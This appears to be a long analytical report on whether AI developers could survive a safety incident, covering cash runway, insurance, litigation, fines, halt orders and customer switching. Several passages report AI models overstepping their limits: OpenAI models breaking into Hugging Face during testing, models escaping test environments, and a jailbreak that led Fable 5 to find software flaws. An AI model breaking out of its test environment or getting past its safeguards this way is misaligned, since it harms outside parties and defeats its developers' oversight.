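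Anthropic's customers mostly pay for what they use, so revenue can fall within days of an incident, while many of its computing bills stay the same. The company warned investors that, because of this mismatch, slower growth than it expects could leave it short of cash and raise its risk of default under its financing agreements, NDTV Profit reported. A default usually lets lenders demand early repayment, which would add to L while the company's cash was falling.

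Anthropic cannot easily cancel its computing contracts. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026) classes $441.7 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancelable and another $218 billion as partly cancelable. The non-cancelable amount includes minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which Anthropic owes whether or not it uses the computers. Anthropic can end those three deals if the supplier seriously breaches the contract and does not fix the breach, but it cannot end them because it has lost its own customers.

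The simple runway formula would therefore overstate how long Anthropic's money would last, because it holds costs constant when they are about to rise. A year-by-year calculation is better. Suppose an incident brings a $20 billion liability and permanently removes 40 percent of revenue. Annualised revenue was about $81 billion at the end of October, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Share Price* (2026), so about $49 billion a year would remain.

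The calculation starts with $249 billion, the September cash plus the money from the IPO and private sale. Other costs are about $22 billion a year, which is four times the third quarter's operating costs, excluding the donation charge and the $10 billion of computing and infrastructure expenses that Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* reported. The calculation spreads the commitments due between the second year and the end of 2030 evenly over that period.

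| | Revenue | Computing commitments | Other costs | Cash at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After paying the liability | | | | $229bn |
| Year 1 | $49bn | $70bn | $22bn | $186bn |
| Year 2 | $49bn | $117bn | $22bn | $96bn |
| Year 3 | $49bn | $117bn | $22bn | $6bn |

The cash lasts about three years. The $20 billion liability shortens that by less than three months, so nearly all the damage comes from losing customers. With no incident and revenue flat at $81 billion, Anthropic would still have had about $50 billion at the end of 2030.

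These assumptions are pessimistic, because they allow for no growth after the incident, no new funding and no concessions from suppliers. Anthropic's annualised revenue grew by $10 billion in October alone. But the contracts only make sense for a company that keeps growing, so an incident could do serious financial harm just by stopping growth.

### OpenAI's finances

OpenAI loses much more than Anthropic and publishes much less. In the third quarter of 2026, it had revenue of about $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*. The loss excludes $2.6 billion that OpenAI paid its staff in shares, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*.

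Operating losses can overstate how fast a developer uses up its cash. In the first quarter OpenAI had an operating loss of $9.3 billion but used only $3.7 billion of cash, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1*. It held more than $73 billion in cash and securities and raised another $15 billion in November.

Two assumptions about its cash use since March give a range for its runway. It may have used about $1.2 billion a month, as in the first quarter, or about $3.6 billion a month, the rate of its adjusted operating loss in the third quarter. *730 Milliarden versprochen, 50 Milliarden Umsatz* (2026) reports that revenue was running at $50 billion a year at the end of November.

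| | Slower cash use | Faster cash use |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated cash, end of November | $78bn | $59bn |
| Runway with no incident | 65 months | 16 months |
| Runway after losing 40% of revenue | 27 months | 11 months |
| Runway with a $20bn liability as well | 20 months | 7 months |

OpenAI could now pay $20 billion from its own cash, though Trout doubted in 2025 that it could. But if it also lost 40 percent of its revenue, it would need new money within 7 to 20 months. Any payments from its March funding round that arrived after the first quarter would extend that period.

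OpenAI's costs are also set to rise. It has promised its suppliers about $730 billion, though many of the contract values are upper limits. Its largest contract, with the cloud company Oracle, is worth about $300 billion over roughly five years from 2027, an average of about $60 billion a year, which is more than OpenAI's current annual revenue. AIStockWire found no disclosed cancellation terms for most of OpenAI's contracts, so outsiders cannot tell how much of this spending OpenAI could avoid after an incident.

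OpenAI had no debt in June 2026, according to *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look* (Dina, 2026). It therefore had no lenders who could demand their money back after bad news, but it still owed payments to the companies whose computers it rented.

### Access to new money

Both companies plan to spend far more than they have, so their survival depends more on future fundraising than on present cash. OpenAI told investors in July that it expected to use up $278 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). That is at least three times its estimated cash, and the forecast does not include an incident.

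A highly valued company can raise a large sum by selling a small share of itself. At its IPO price, Anthropic's issued shares were worth about $1.1 trillion. Raising $20 billion at that price would give new investors about 1.8 percent of the company. Even after a 90 percent fall in the price, it would give them about 15 percent. That dilution would hurt existing shareholders, but the company would survive.

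New investors will cover the cost of an incident only if they expect the business to be worth more than that cost afterwards. While lawsuits are pending, investors may not know how large the cost will be, and they may all wait even if the company is sound. Character.AI, with heavy losses and unresolved lawsuits, never found a workable funding offer.

Investors can also withdraw from the whole industry at once. AI shares fell sharply in the autumn of 2026 for reasons unrelated to any safety incident. Investors worried that spending on AI was not earning returns quickly enough and that political opposition would slow data-centre construction, according to *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026). Many AI companies postponed their listings to 2027.

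OpenAI hoped to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. It lowered its target to between $15 billion and $20 billion and accepted a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). Anthropic raised more than it had planned, but its shares opened at $111.50 on November 19 and fell below the $83 offer price within five days, according to *Anthropic breaks below $83 IPO price as debut rally unravels* (2026).

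The two strongest developers could still raise money, though one of them had to accept worse terms. A smaller company that had a fatal accident in the same month would have been asking for help from investors who were already reducing their exposure to AI. A very serious incident could also cause such a fall by itself, since investors might expect new restrictions on every developer.

Some promised money comes with conditions. Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI but paid only $15 billion at first. It will reportedly pay the other $35 billion only if OpenAI lists its shares or achieves "artificial general intelligence", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's up to $110 billion raise lines up almost exactly* (2026). OpenAI has since delayed its listing, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, cited safety concerns. If the condition still applies, an incident that delayed the listing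 further could also hold back the $35 billion. A forecaster should count conditional money in C only after it has arrived.

Suppliers might also help a developer absorb a loss. Amazon owns nearly 11 percent of Anthropic and Alphabet nearly 10 percent, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026). At the IPO price, Amazon's stake was worth about $159 billion, more than the $110 billion that Anthropic has promised to spend with it. Amazon would have good reason to postpone some bills if that kept Anthropic in business.

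Not every supplier could afford to. Oracle's debts, including leases, were recently about $167 billion, and its credit rating is one step above junk. Its shares fell 9.4 percent on December 4 after a report that OpenAI's revenue was almost 20 percent below its internal target. According to *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $81 billion offering* (2026), Anthropic warned in its prospectus that some suppliers rely on outside financing and might deliver computing capacity late, at a higher price or not at all if that financing became unavailable.

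### Rich parents

If a developer belongs to a larger company, its own cash is a poor predictor of how long it will last. Alphabet could pay for a $20 billion liability at Waymo, and its money protects Waymo from an investor panic that might put an independent robotaxi company out of business. But a parent can usually close a unit and lose only what it has already invested, so its wealth doesn't guarantee that it will pay.

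Whether the parent keeps funding a unit depends on what the unit will be worth compared with how much more money it needs. Suppose a unit needs another $20 billion and should then be worth $30 billion, which gives the parent a reason to continue. If an accident delays the product, raising the remaining cost to $25 billion and lowering the expected value to $22 billion, the parent would save $3 billion by closing the unit, even if it could easily afford the $25 billion. General Motors made this kind of comparison when it stopped funding Cruise.

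For a developer owned by a parent company, a forecaster should estimate how long the parent will keep funding it, rather than its runway. Useful signs are whether the developer is central to the parent's main business, whether outside investors share the cost, and whether the parent could move the same engineers to less expensive work.

### What insurance covers

Insurance reduces L by the amount the insurer pays, if the insurer accepts the claim and pays before the developer runs out of cash. Few ordinary business policies mention AI, but many cover some of the harms it causes. A general liability policy might pay if an AI agent built into a physical product injured someone, and some cyber policies might pay if a badly built agent caused a data breach. According to Trout's 2025 paper, insurance brokers expect existing policies to cover most of the AI harms seen so far, such as false statements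 by chatbots and copyright violations.

Cover for catastrophes is much more limited. Trout thinks existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. Policies also treat all lawsuits over the same underlying mistake as one claim, and limit the payment per claim. If the limit is $5 million and one data breach leads to 50 lawsuits, the insurer pays at most $5 million in total. A fault in a widely used AI model could lead to thousands of lawsuits that count as one claim.

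A few companies, such as airlines and nuclear operators, have combined several policies to get cover in the low tens of billions of dollars. AI developers have found much less. In 2025, OpenAI could not buy as much insurance as it might need for its lawsuits (Econofact, *Can Companies Insure Against AI's Growing Risks?*, 2026). Anthropic warned in its IPO filing that the entire insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident (CBS News, *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*).

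Some developers have considered "self-insuring", which means setting aside investors' money to pay claims. Large groups such as Google and Microsoft own insurance subsidiaries, called captives, that cover their parents. Both arrangements help with planning, but they bring in no outside money. Treating the reserve as insurance while also including it in C counts it twice.

Insurers can also withdraw cover after a disaster in which the developer had no part. They lost $32.5 billion in the September 11 attacks and then quickly limited terrorism cover or stopped selling it. Trout thinks a large AI incident could have the same effect. He proposes that AI companies form a mutual, a non-profit insurer owned by its policyholders, as nuclear operators have done. Members would share losses and check one another's safety practices. But there are only a few large developers, so one very large claim would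 fall heavily on the other members, possibly while investors were abandoning all of them.

### Catastrophe bonds

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes raising the money from investors instead, through catastrophe bonds of the kind that already cover hurricanes and earthquakes. They would work in four steps:

1. A developer sets up a separate legal entity, which sells bonds to investors such as hedge funds.
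2. The entity keeps the investors' money in safe assets.
3. The developer pays the investors a yearly fee, which would be lower for developers with better safety ratings.
4. If a disaster meets the bond's conditions, some or all of the money goes towards the damage, and the investors lose it. Otherwise they get it back when the bond ends.

The condition for payment, called the trigger, could be a court award, a measurable event or a level of losses across the industry. Court awards are accurate but slow, and a developer with seven months of cash left might fail before the bond paid out. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources, would release money faster but might not match the harm that actually occurs.

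The proposal assumes that investors expect to lose 2 percent of their money a year and want a further four to six times that amount for taking such an uncertain risk. The yearly fee is then

2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14% of the cover

If five large developers each paid $10 million a year, the $50 million would support about $350 million to $500 million of cover. According to AI Frontiers, the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years. The 2 percent is a guess, because there have been no AI catastrophes from which to calculate it.

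Even $500 million is only 2.5 percent of Trout's $20 billion, and Anthropic earned more than $500 million every three days in the third quarter. For a company the size of Character.AI, $100 million of cover could equal or exceed the value of everything it owned. That cover would cost $10 million to $14 million a year, or about two to three months of revenue at Character.AI's highest monthly level.

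One clear advantage of the bonds over a new share sale is that the money would already be in the separate entity, and investors could not withdraw it if the developer got into trouble. But investors might demand a high fee to buy the bonds, because an AI catastrophe would probably push down AI shares.

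## Legal exposure: damages, fines and orders to stop

Damages and fines add to L, the immediate liability in the runway formula, while a halt order raises r, the share of revenue lost. Damages have no fixed limit but usually take years to fall due, and the law caps most fines. A halt order requires no payment, but it can end sales the same day.

### What an injured person has to prove

In the United States, most injury claims against AI developers rest on tort law, the rules on compensation for harm that courts have built up case by case. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, the Yale law professor Ramakrishnan argues that negligence should be the main basis for such claims. To prove negligence, the claimant has to show that the developer owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and by that failure caused an injury the law compensates.

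A common test of reasonable care compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it should prevent. Leaving the precaution out is careless if

B < P × H

where B is its cost, P is the amount by which it would reduce the chance of harm, and H is the size of the harm. Suppose better isolation of test computers costs $1 million and cuts the chance of a $100 million break-in by two percentage points. The expected saving is $2 million, so a developer that skipped the isolation was careless.

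A developer can be liable for skipping a precaution even if its competitors skipped it too. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, cite a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio. Most tugs had none, but the court still found fault because a radio cost little compared with the lost cargo. They argue that voluntary standards, such as the US government's AI Risk Management Framework, can therefore serve as legal evidence of what a reasonable developer would do.

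Product liability is easier for the claimant in one respect, because a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product even if it was careful. The argument is therefore about the product's design or warnings rather than the company's conduct. But courts disagree about whether this kind of software is a product. According to McWaters and Stubblefield (2026), a California court ruled in 2023 that social media platforms are not products, but let negligence claims against them go ahead. OpenAI similarly argues that ChatGPT is not a product. The AI LEAD Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in 2025, would apply product-liability standards to AI developers, according to the National Law Review.

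Claimants may not need to win that argument. In March 2026 a jury found that the companies behind Instagram and YouTube were negligent in designing and running their platforms. The law firm Epstein Becker Green reports that the judge let the jury treat the design of an algorithm as the company's own conduct rather than as protected publication of other people's speech. People suing chatbot developers can use the same reasoning.

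Product liability also fits poorly when a developer uses a model only inside the company, as OpenAI was doing when its models broke into Hugging Face. Ramakrishnan proposes a new negligence rule for such cases. If a model does something closely comparable to a crime or a deliberate wrong, the claimant could go before a jury without further proof that the developer was careless. For example, a hospital attacked by an escaped model would not have to identify the faulty safeguard. The rule would make large awards more likely, but courts have not generally adopted it.

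### Why causation is hard

The actions of a user or another company often come between the model's output and the harm. The claimant has to show that the harm would not have happened without the developer's fault, and that it was a foreseeable result. WSHB, another law firm, expects that in suicide cases it will be hard to separate the effect of a chatbot's replies from that of the user's existing mental condition.

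OpenAI has relied on this in court. When the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued over his suicide, it answered that his own misuse of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to the harm (Hindustan Times, *From murders to suicides*). It also faces suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, whose accused gunman had used ChatGPT, and argues that a chatbot is not liable for the criminal use of factual information (Field 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). After the claimants amended their suits, OpenAI again asked the court to dismiss them, Mathur-Ashton reported in late November (2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

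Statistics alone seldom settle causation for one person. Suppose a chatbot raises the rate of a certain injury among its heaviest users from 10 to 14 per 100,000. Four of every 14 injuries would not have happened without it, so the chance that it caused any particular one is 29 percent. Civil courts normally require more than 50 percent. On this evidence all 14 claimants would lose, although the chatbot injured four of them. In general,

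probability of causation = (RR − 1) / RR

where RR is the injury rate among users divided by the rate among similar people who don't use the product. The result passes 50 percent only if the product more than doubles the risk. But chatbot claimants have something that most people exposed to a chemical lack: a transcript of what the product told them.

If another company has built a service on the model, claimants may sue both that company and the developer. K&L Gates (2026) expects them to test legal theories that would hold the seller of the service and its suppliers liable. This could spread the cost, or leave the developer with most of it if the smaller company has no money. California's AB 316 stops defendants from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously.

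Plaintiffs' early procedural victories are weak evidence of how many claims will succeed. In April 2026 a federal judge ruled that OpenAI had to defend a suit over a man who killed his mother and himself. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Defend Federal Suit Over ChatGPT-Linked Deaths* (2026), the judge decided only that a similar case in a state court did not displace this one. The ruling did not settle whether ChatGPT caused the deaths. Two months earlier, according to the National Law Review, California's courts had put twelve other cases against OpenAI under joint management, which saves legal costs but makes it more likely that many claims will be settled at once.

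### The state suits against OpenAI

A state suing under its consumer protection law can win penalties by showing that the company misled people about safety, without proving that a chatbot caused a particular death. At least twelve states sued OpenAI between June and November 2026.

| State | Filed in 2026 | Main allegation | What the state wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | June | OpenAI hid ChatGPT's dangers | No new models without outside approval; no ChatGPT for minors |
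| Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska, West Virginia | October 14 | OpenAI misled parents and other users about safety | Penalties and safer practices; Arkansas also wants limits on advanced testing and self-improving models |
| Texas | October | OpenAI marketed an unsafe product as reliable | Remedies under its deceptive-practices law |
| California | November 16 | OpenAI tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards | New practices and surrender of profits |
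| Oregon | November 17 | OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe for children | At least $2.035 billion and stronger safeguards |

Bernard and Hendrix (2026) found in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the eight October suits use the same outside lawyers and share long identical passages. Most claims concern harm to users, but the suits also cite the Hugging Face intrusion, and Iowa brings a separate claim over the testing of autonomous agents. Texas sued later that month, according to The Post Newspaper's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026).

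California's suit against OpenAI is mainly about the intrusion. The state calls it the foreseeable result of testing dangerous models in a flawed environment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If OpenAI is right, Anthropic could face a similar suit over its own intrusions.

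None of the states has won a judgment so far. Florida's case, the oldest, spent part of the summer in a dispute over which court should hear it, and a federal judge sent it back to the state courts in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). OpenAI therefore has to fight in many state courts, and winning in one doesn't protect it in the others. Some of the evidence may also be out of date, because OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August, though Oregon alleges that its safeguards are easy to bypass.

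KLCC's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026) reported that Oregon is demanding $2.035 billion, or about $475 for each of the state's roughly 4.3 million residents. The same amount per person nationwide would be about $160 billion, which gives a rough idea of the most the states could ask for and is at least twice OpenAI's estimated cash.

A settlement would probably be much smaller. The nearest precedent is Meta's $18 billion child-safety settlement in August 2026, described in Arab News' *Eight US states sue AI giant OpenAI*. Paying the same sum would use 23 to 31 percent of OpenAI's estimated cash and shorten its runway by 5 to 15 months, depending on how fast it is spending. A settlement also might not end the matter, since Florida and New Mexico rejected Meta's, according to Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*.

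### How Anthropic absorbed $1.5 billion

Anthropic has already survived one large claim. In September 2025 it agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors and publishers because it had downloaded pirated copies of their books. That was more than its revenue for that quarter, $1.4 billion, but investors had just put $13 billion into the company, and the agreement spread the payments over about two years. The settlement received final approval in July 2026, The Rio Times reported. By the third quarter of 2026, $1.5 billion was about eight days' revenue.

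A verdict could have cost Anthropic far more than the settlement did. US copyright law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each work that a company wilfully copies, and the settlement covered about 480,000 works. The theoretical maximum was therefore about $72 billion, and Anthropic paid around 2 percent of that.

The case shows that a growing developer can pay a settlement that looks enormous at the time. It is weaker evidence about safety incidents, because the way Anthropic obtained books gave customers no reason to fear its models, and the company kept its revenue while it paid. The settlement also set a fixed cost for those past claims. After a fatal accident, a developer might still be facing new claimants while losing customers.

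### Fines

The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $60 billion in turnover, the ceiling is

0.03 × $60 billion = $1.8 billion

or 11 days' revenue. A fine of that size would hurt, but it would not bankrupt a developer with billions in cash.

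Small companies are more exposed because the €15 million figure applies to any developer with turnover below €500 million. For a company the size of Character.AI, it would equal about three months of revenue at the company's peak rate.

The percentage applies to turnover in the previous financial year, which helps fast-growing developers. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $9 billion a year at the end of 2025, according to *Anthropic's $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed*, from the investor newsletter Weiss Ratings. A fine in 2026 could therefore have been at most about $270 million, which was less than two days' revenue by the third quarter.

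The Commission has had the power to fine these developers only since August 2, 2026, so there is no record of how long a case takes. Its first fine under a similar law, the Digital Services Act, was €120 million against the social network X, and it came two years after the Commission opened the case.

American state laws on the most powerful models set much lower maximum penalties. California's SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation, which a company with $60 billion in yearly revenue takes in about every nine minutes. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

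Ordinary consumer protection laws can produce larger penalties because they have no overall limit. Texas allows up to $10,000 per violation, and Oregon allows up to $25,000 per wilful violation. At Oregon's maximum, 81,400 violations would add up to the $2.035 billion the state is demanding. The total therefore depends mostly on what a court counts as one violation, which could be each misleading advertisement or each customer who relied on it.

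### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a US government order barring all foreign nationals from its two newest models, even those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The government issued the order under export-control powers and cited national security. One of the models, Fable 5, was on general sale, while the related Mythos 5 was more restricted.

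Anthropic disabled both models for every customer that day. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said this was the only way to be sure of complying, and that the company's other models would stay available. A ban on some users can cut off all users if the developer can't tell which ones are banned. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised other developers to consider whether they need ways to check users' nationality.

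The government did not detail its concern in the letter. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting around a model's safeguards, that made Fable 5 find flaws in software. Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration and objected that the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them. There was no known harm, so the incident was at most a near miss.

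Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend. Two weeks after the order, the Commerce Department allowed it to release Mythos 5 to certain trusted partners but kept the restrictions on Fable 5 (Fortune, 2026). The department withdrew all the controls on June 30, after 18 days, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 went back on sale worldwide the next day.

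In return, Anthropic had strengthened its safeguards by training a new filter. According to the Free Press Journal, the filter blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, and government researchers tested it. The filter also rejects some harmless requests, so customers got back a slightly less useful product.

The cost of the suspension is not publicly known, but revenue sets an upper limit. Anthropic had revenue of more than $47 billion a year when it launched Fable 5, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5*. At that rate, losing every sale for 18 days would have cost about $2.3 billion. If the two models brought in a tenth of sales and no customer switched to another Anthropic model, the loss would have been about $230 million.

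Anthropic's accounts show no obvious damage from the suspension. Its revenue more than doubled that quarter, though growth that fast could easily hide a loss of a few hundred million dollars. Still, the order did not threaten Anthropic's survival, because the company had older models to sell and could satisfy the government quickly.

The government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

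### The Pentagon's designation

A government can also damage a developer for reasons unrelated to an incident. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and in March it designated the company a supply-chain risk. By mid-June the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models, according to Fortune (2026).

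Courts have disagreed about whether this was lawful. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

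Anthropic kept growing despite losing this customer. A developer that depended on government contracts might not have survived six months of litigation. No safety incident led to the designation, so the risk of such a dispute belongs in the baseline. Including it in the estimated effect of an accident would count it twice.

### Who else could stop a model

The AI Act lets the Commission evaluate a general-purpose model, demand that the developer reduce serious risks, and restrict or withdraw the model in the EU. The developer would lose its European sales but could continue elsewhere. It is less clear whether the Commission could act over the 2026 intrusions, because some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers models that escape during testing.

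Three major proposals before the US Congress would let a new regulator in the Commerce Department block dangerous models, according to the news site Transformer. None was law on December 4. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act goes furthest on releases by requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would also let the government limit how fast models' capabilities grow and make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm outsiders. Anthropic has circulated a narrower bill, under which the government would have to show a court that a catastrophe was imminent.

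State courts might act sooner. In September, Florida asked a judge to temporarily bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent approval (WLRN, *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*, 2026). Three days earlier, OpenAI had announced that it was pausing training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards. An order against development would not affect current sales, but it could stop the growth OpenAI needs to pay for its computing contracts.

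### Whether halt orders are more dangerous than fines

A fine takes a fixed sum, while a halt order takes revenue for as long as it lasts. The maximum EU fine equals 3 percent of a year's revenue, so a halt order costs more than that fine once it has lasted longer than

d = (0.03 × 365) / h ≈ 11 / h days

where h is the share of revenue it stops. For a halt to all sales, that is 11 days. For a halt to a fifth of sales, it is 55 days.

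The table uses the hypothetical developer from the discussion of runway. It has $20 billion in cash and $5 billion in monthly revenue, and it loses $0.5 billion a month. Its costs stay the same throughout, and customers return when a temporary halt ends.

| Event | Direct cost | Runway |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 40 months |
| Maximum EU fine | $1.8 billion | 36 months |
| 18-day halt to a fifth of sales | $0.6 billion | 39 months |
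| 18-day halt to all sales | $3 billion | 34 months |
| Indefinite halt to a fifth of sales | $1 billion a month | 13 months |
| Indefinite halt to half of sales | $2.5 billion a month | 7 months |
| Indefinite halt to all sales | $5 billion a month | 4 months |

Halt orders threaten survival more than fines do if they are indefinite and cover a main product. Short orders do not, since even a complete 18-day halt does only slightly more damage than the maximum fine. The real cases fit this pattern, though they are limited evidence. California's suspension of Cruise's permits had no end date and covered all its driverless business in the state, while the Fable 5 order left Anthropic most of its products and ended within three weeks.

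An order's expected length therefore matters more than its wording. The length depends on whether the developer can fix the problem and prove that it is fixed, and on how much the government needs the product. Going to court may not help in time. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon took about six months to reach an appeals ruling.

### The danger from mass claims

Damages could still be the greater threat over several years. An official can lift a halt order after a short negotiation, as happened with Fable 5, but nobody can withdraw thousands of private claims on the claimants' behalf. New claimants can keep appearing even after the company has fixed the product.

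Suppose the same developer has no halt order but, two years after an incident, starts paying 20,000 claims a year at an average of $400,000 each. That is $8 billion a year, or about $0.67 billion a month. The developer loses $12 billion in the first two years at its old rate, which leaves $8 billion. Its monthly loss then rises to $1.17 billion, and it runs out of cash in month 31. A check after the first year would have shown $14 billion in cash and no legal bills.

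Asbestos lawsuits slowly bankrupted many companies. A developer that depends on new funding could fail sooner, because unresolved suits can put investors off, as they probably did at Character.AI.

This outcome is less likely for a strong developer because each claimant has to prove causation separately, many will settle for less than they asked, and a settlement can spread payments over years. If the company is still growing, the payments may be small relative to its size by the time they are due, as they were for Anthropic after its copyright settlement. The risk is greatest if the incident also stops the company's growth.

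A halt order is the main legal danger in the first year for a developer with one product and little cash. A rich developer with several products faces a larger danger from a catastrophe that leads to claims exceeding the developer's assets.

### Making rivals share the bill

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that other AI companies pay any damages that a developer cannot afford. US states already use a similar system for insurance. When an insurer becomes insolvent, a fund paid for by the other insurers covers its customers' claims.

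Each rival's payment would depend on how risky it is. Friedman suggests measuring this from inputs such as computing power, the size of its models and its AI revenue. If D is the damages, A is what the responsible developer can pay, and wᵢ is the risk score of rival i, then

payment by rival i = (D − A) × wᵢ / (sum of all rivals' scores)

If an accident causes $50 billion in damages and the developer can pay only $20 billion, three rivals with scores of 5, 3 and 2 would cover the rest by paying $15 billion, $9 billion and $6 billion. Friedman expects this threat to make companies watch one another's safety practices and share tools for controlling models. But the suggested inputs to the scores mostly measure size, so a large, careful company could pay more than a small, reckless one.

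Whether the scheme saves the liable developer depends on when its rivals start paying. If they pay only after it has run out of money, the scheme compensates victims but doesn't save the company. This version gives developers the strongest reason to be careful. Friedman also considers an earlier trigger, such as any judgment above a set sum, because a developer's collapse could interrupt important safety work or let less scrupulous buyers acquire its technology. With an earlier trigger, developers might take more risks, since others would pay part of the cost. To limit this, the rivals' money could be a loan that the developer has to repay.

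Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, all American nuclear reactor owners contribute if the damages from an accident exceed the operator's own insurance, and the law caps total liability. Kierans and colleagues note that the cap does not limit the harm an accident can do. A similar cap for AI would improve a developer's chance of survival, but victims could go unpaid for damages above it.

Without a cap, shared liability could spread failure from one company to another. In the example, a rival that owed $6 billion but had only $4 billion would fail without having an incident of its own. A forecaster would then have to add the chance of failure from a competitor's accident to every developer's baseline risk.

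## Substitutability: who could replace the developer, and how fast

The runway calculations above used assumed revenue losses of 10 or 40 percent after an incident. The actual loss depends largely on the developer's substitutability, meaning how quickly and cheaply customers, partners and the state could replace what it supplies.

A developer is more likely to survive an incident if no rival can do the same job, because customers have to stay even if they no longer trust the company, and the government has a reason to rescue it. If a rival can do the job, as other auditors could for Arthur Andersen's clients, customers can leave within days, and the government loses little if the developer closes.

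### Customers who already have a second supplier

Many businesses already pay more than one AI developer, so they could move work to a rival without signing a new contract. Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026) reported in May that 52 percent of the businesses using OpenAI or Anthropic used both. Ramp provides corporate cards and bill payment to more than 70,000 American businesses, so it can see what they buy, but they are not a random sample.

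Large companies spread their work even more widely. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) surveyed executives at 100 of the world's biggest companies and found that 81 percent were using or testing three or more model families, up from 68 percent less than a year earlier. Wang, Kahl and Xu work for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which owns shares in OpenAI.

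Businesses often add a new AI supplier without leaving the old one. In February, Ramp (2026) found that about 79 percent of Anthropic's business customers also paid OpenAI, and that about 4 percent of each company's business customers cancelled each month. It concluded that Anthropic was growing mainly because OpenAI's customers were adding it. In May, Ramp reported that 43 percent of Anthropic's customers had switched from another vendor, which is hard to reconcile with the February finding unless some of them kept paying the old vendor too.

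Consumers leave faster. Egan, Russel and colleagues used card payments to study Americans who paid for AI services up to April 2026 (*Competition in Generative AI*, 2026). Depending on the provider, only 20 to 45 percent of subscribers were still paying after a year. Switching rose around major model releases, and people cared much less about which provider they had than about having AI at all. The card records exclude free users and corporate accounts (Market Business News, *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear*).

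These customers left without any incident, so their departures belong in the baseline. But at these rates, an incident could do great damage just by discouraging new customers. A developer that signed up nobody new would lose 39 percent of its business customers in a year, at 4 percent a month, and 55 to 80 percent of its consumer subscribers.

### What switching costs

Someone who uses a chatbot to draft letters can change provider in minutes. A bank that has built a customer-service system on a model has to rewrite its prompts (the model's standing instructions), reconnect the model to its databases, test the new answers and get the new supplier through its security and legal checks. In a survey by the investment firm Madrona, reported in Subscription Insider's *Survey*, 52 percent of respondents named security, privacy or compliance requirements among the main reasons AI pilot projects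 had stalled. A business that already pays two suppliers has probably finished its security and legal checks on both.

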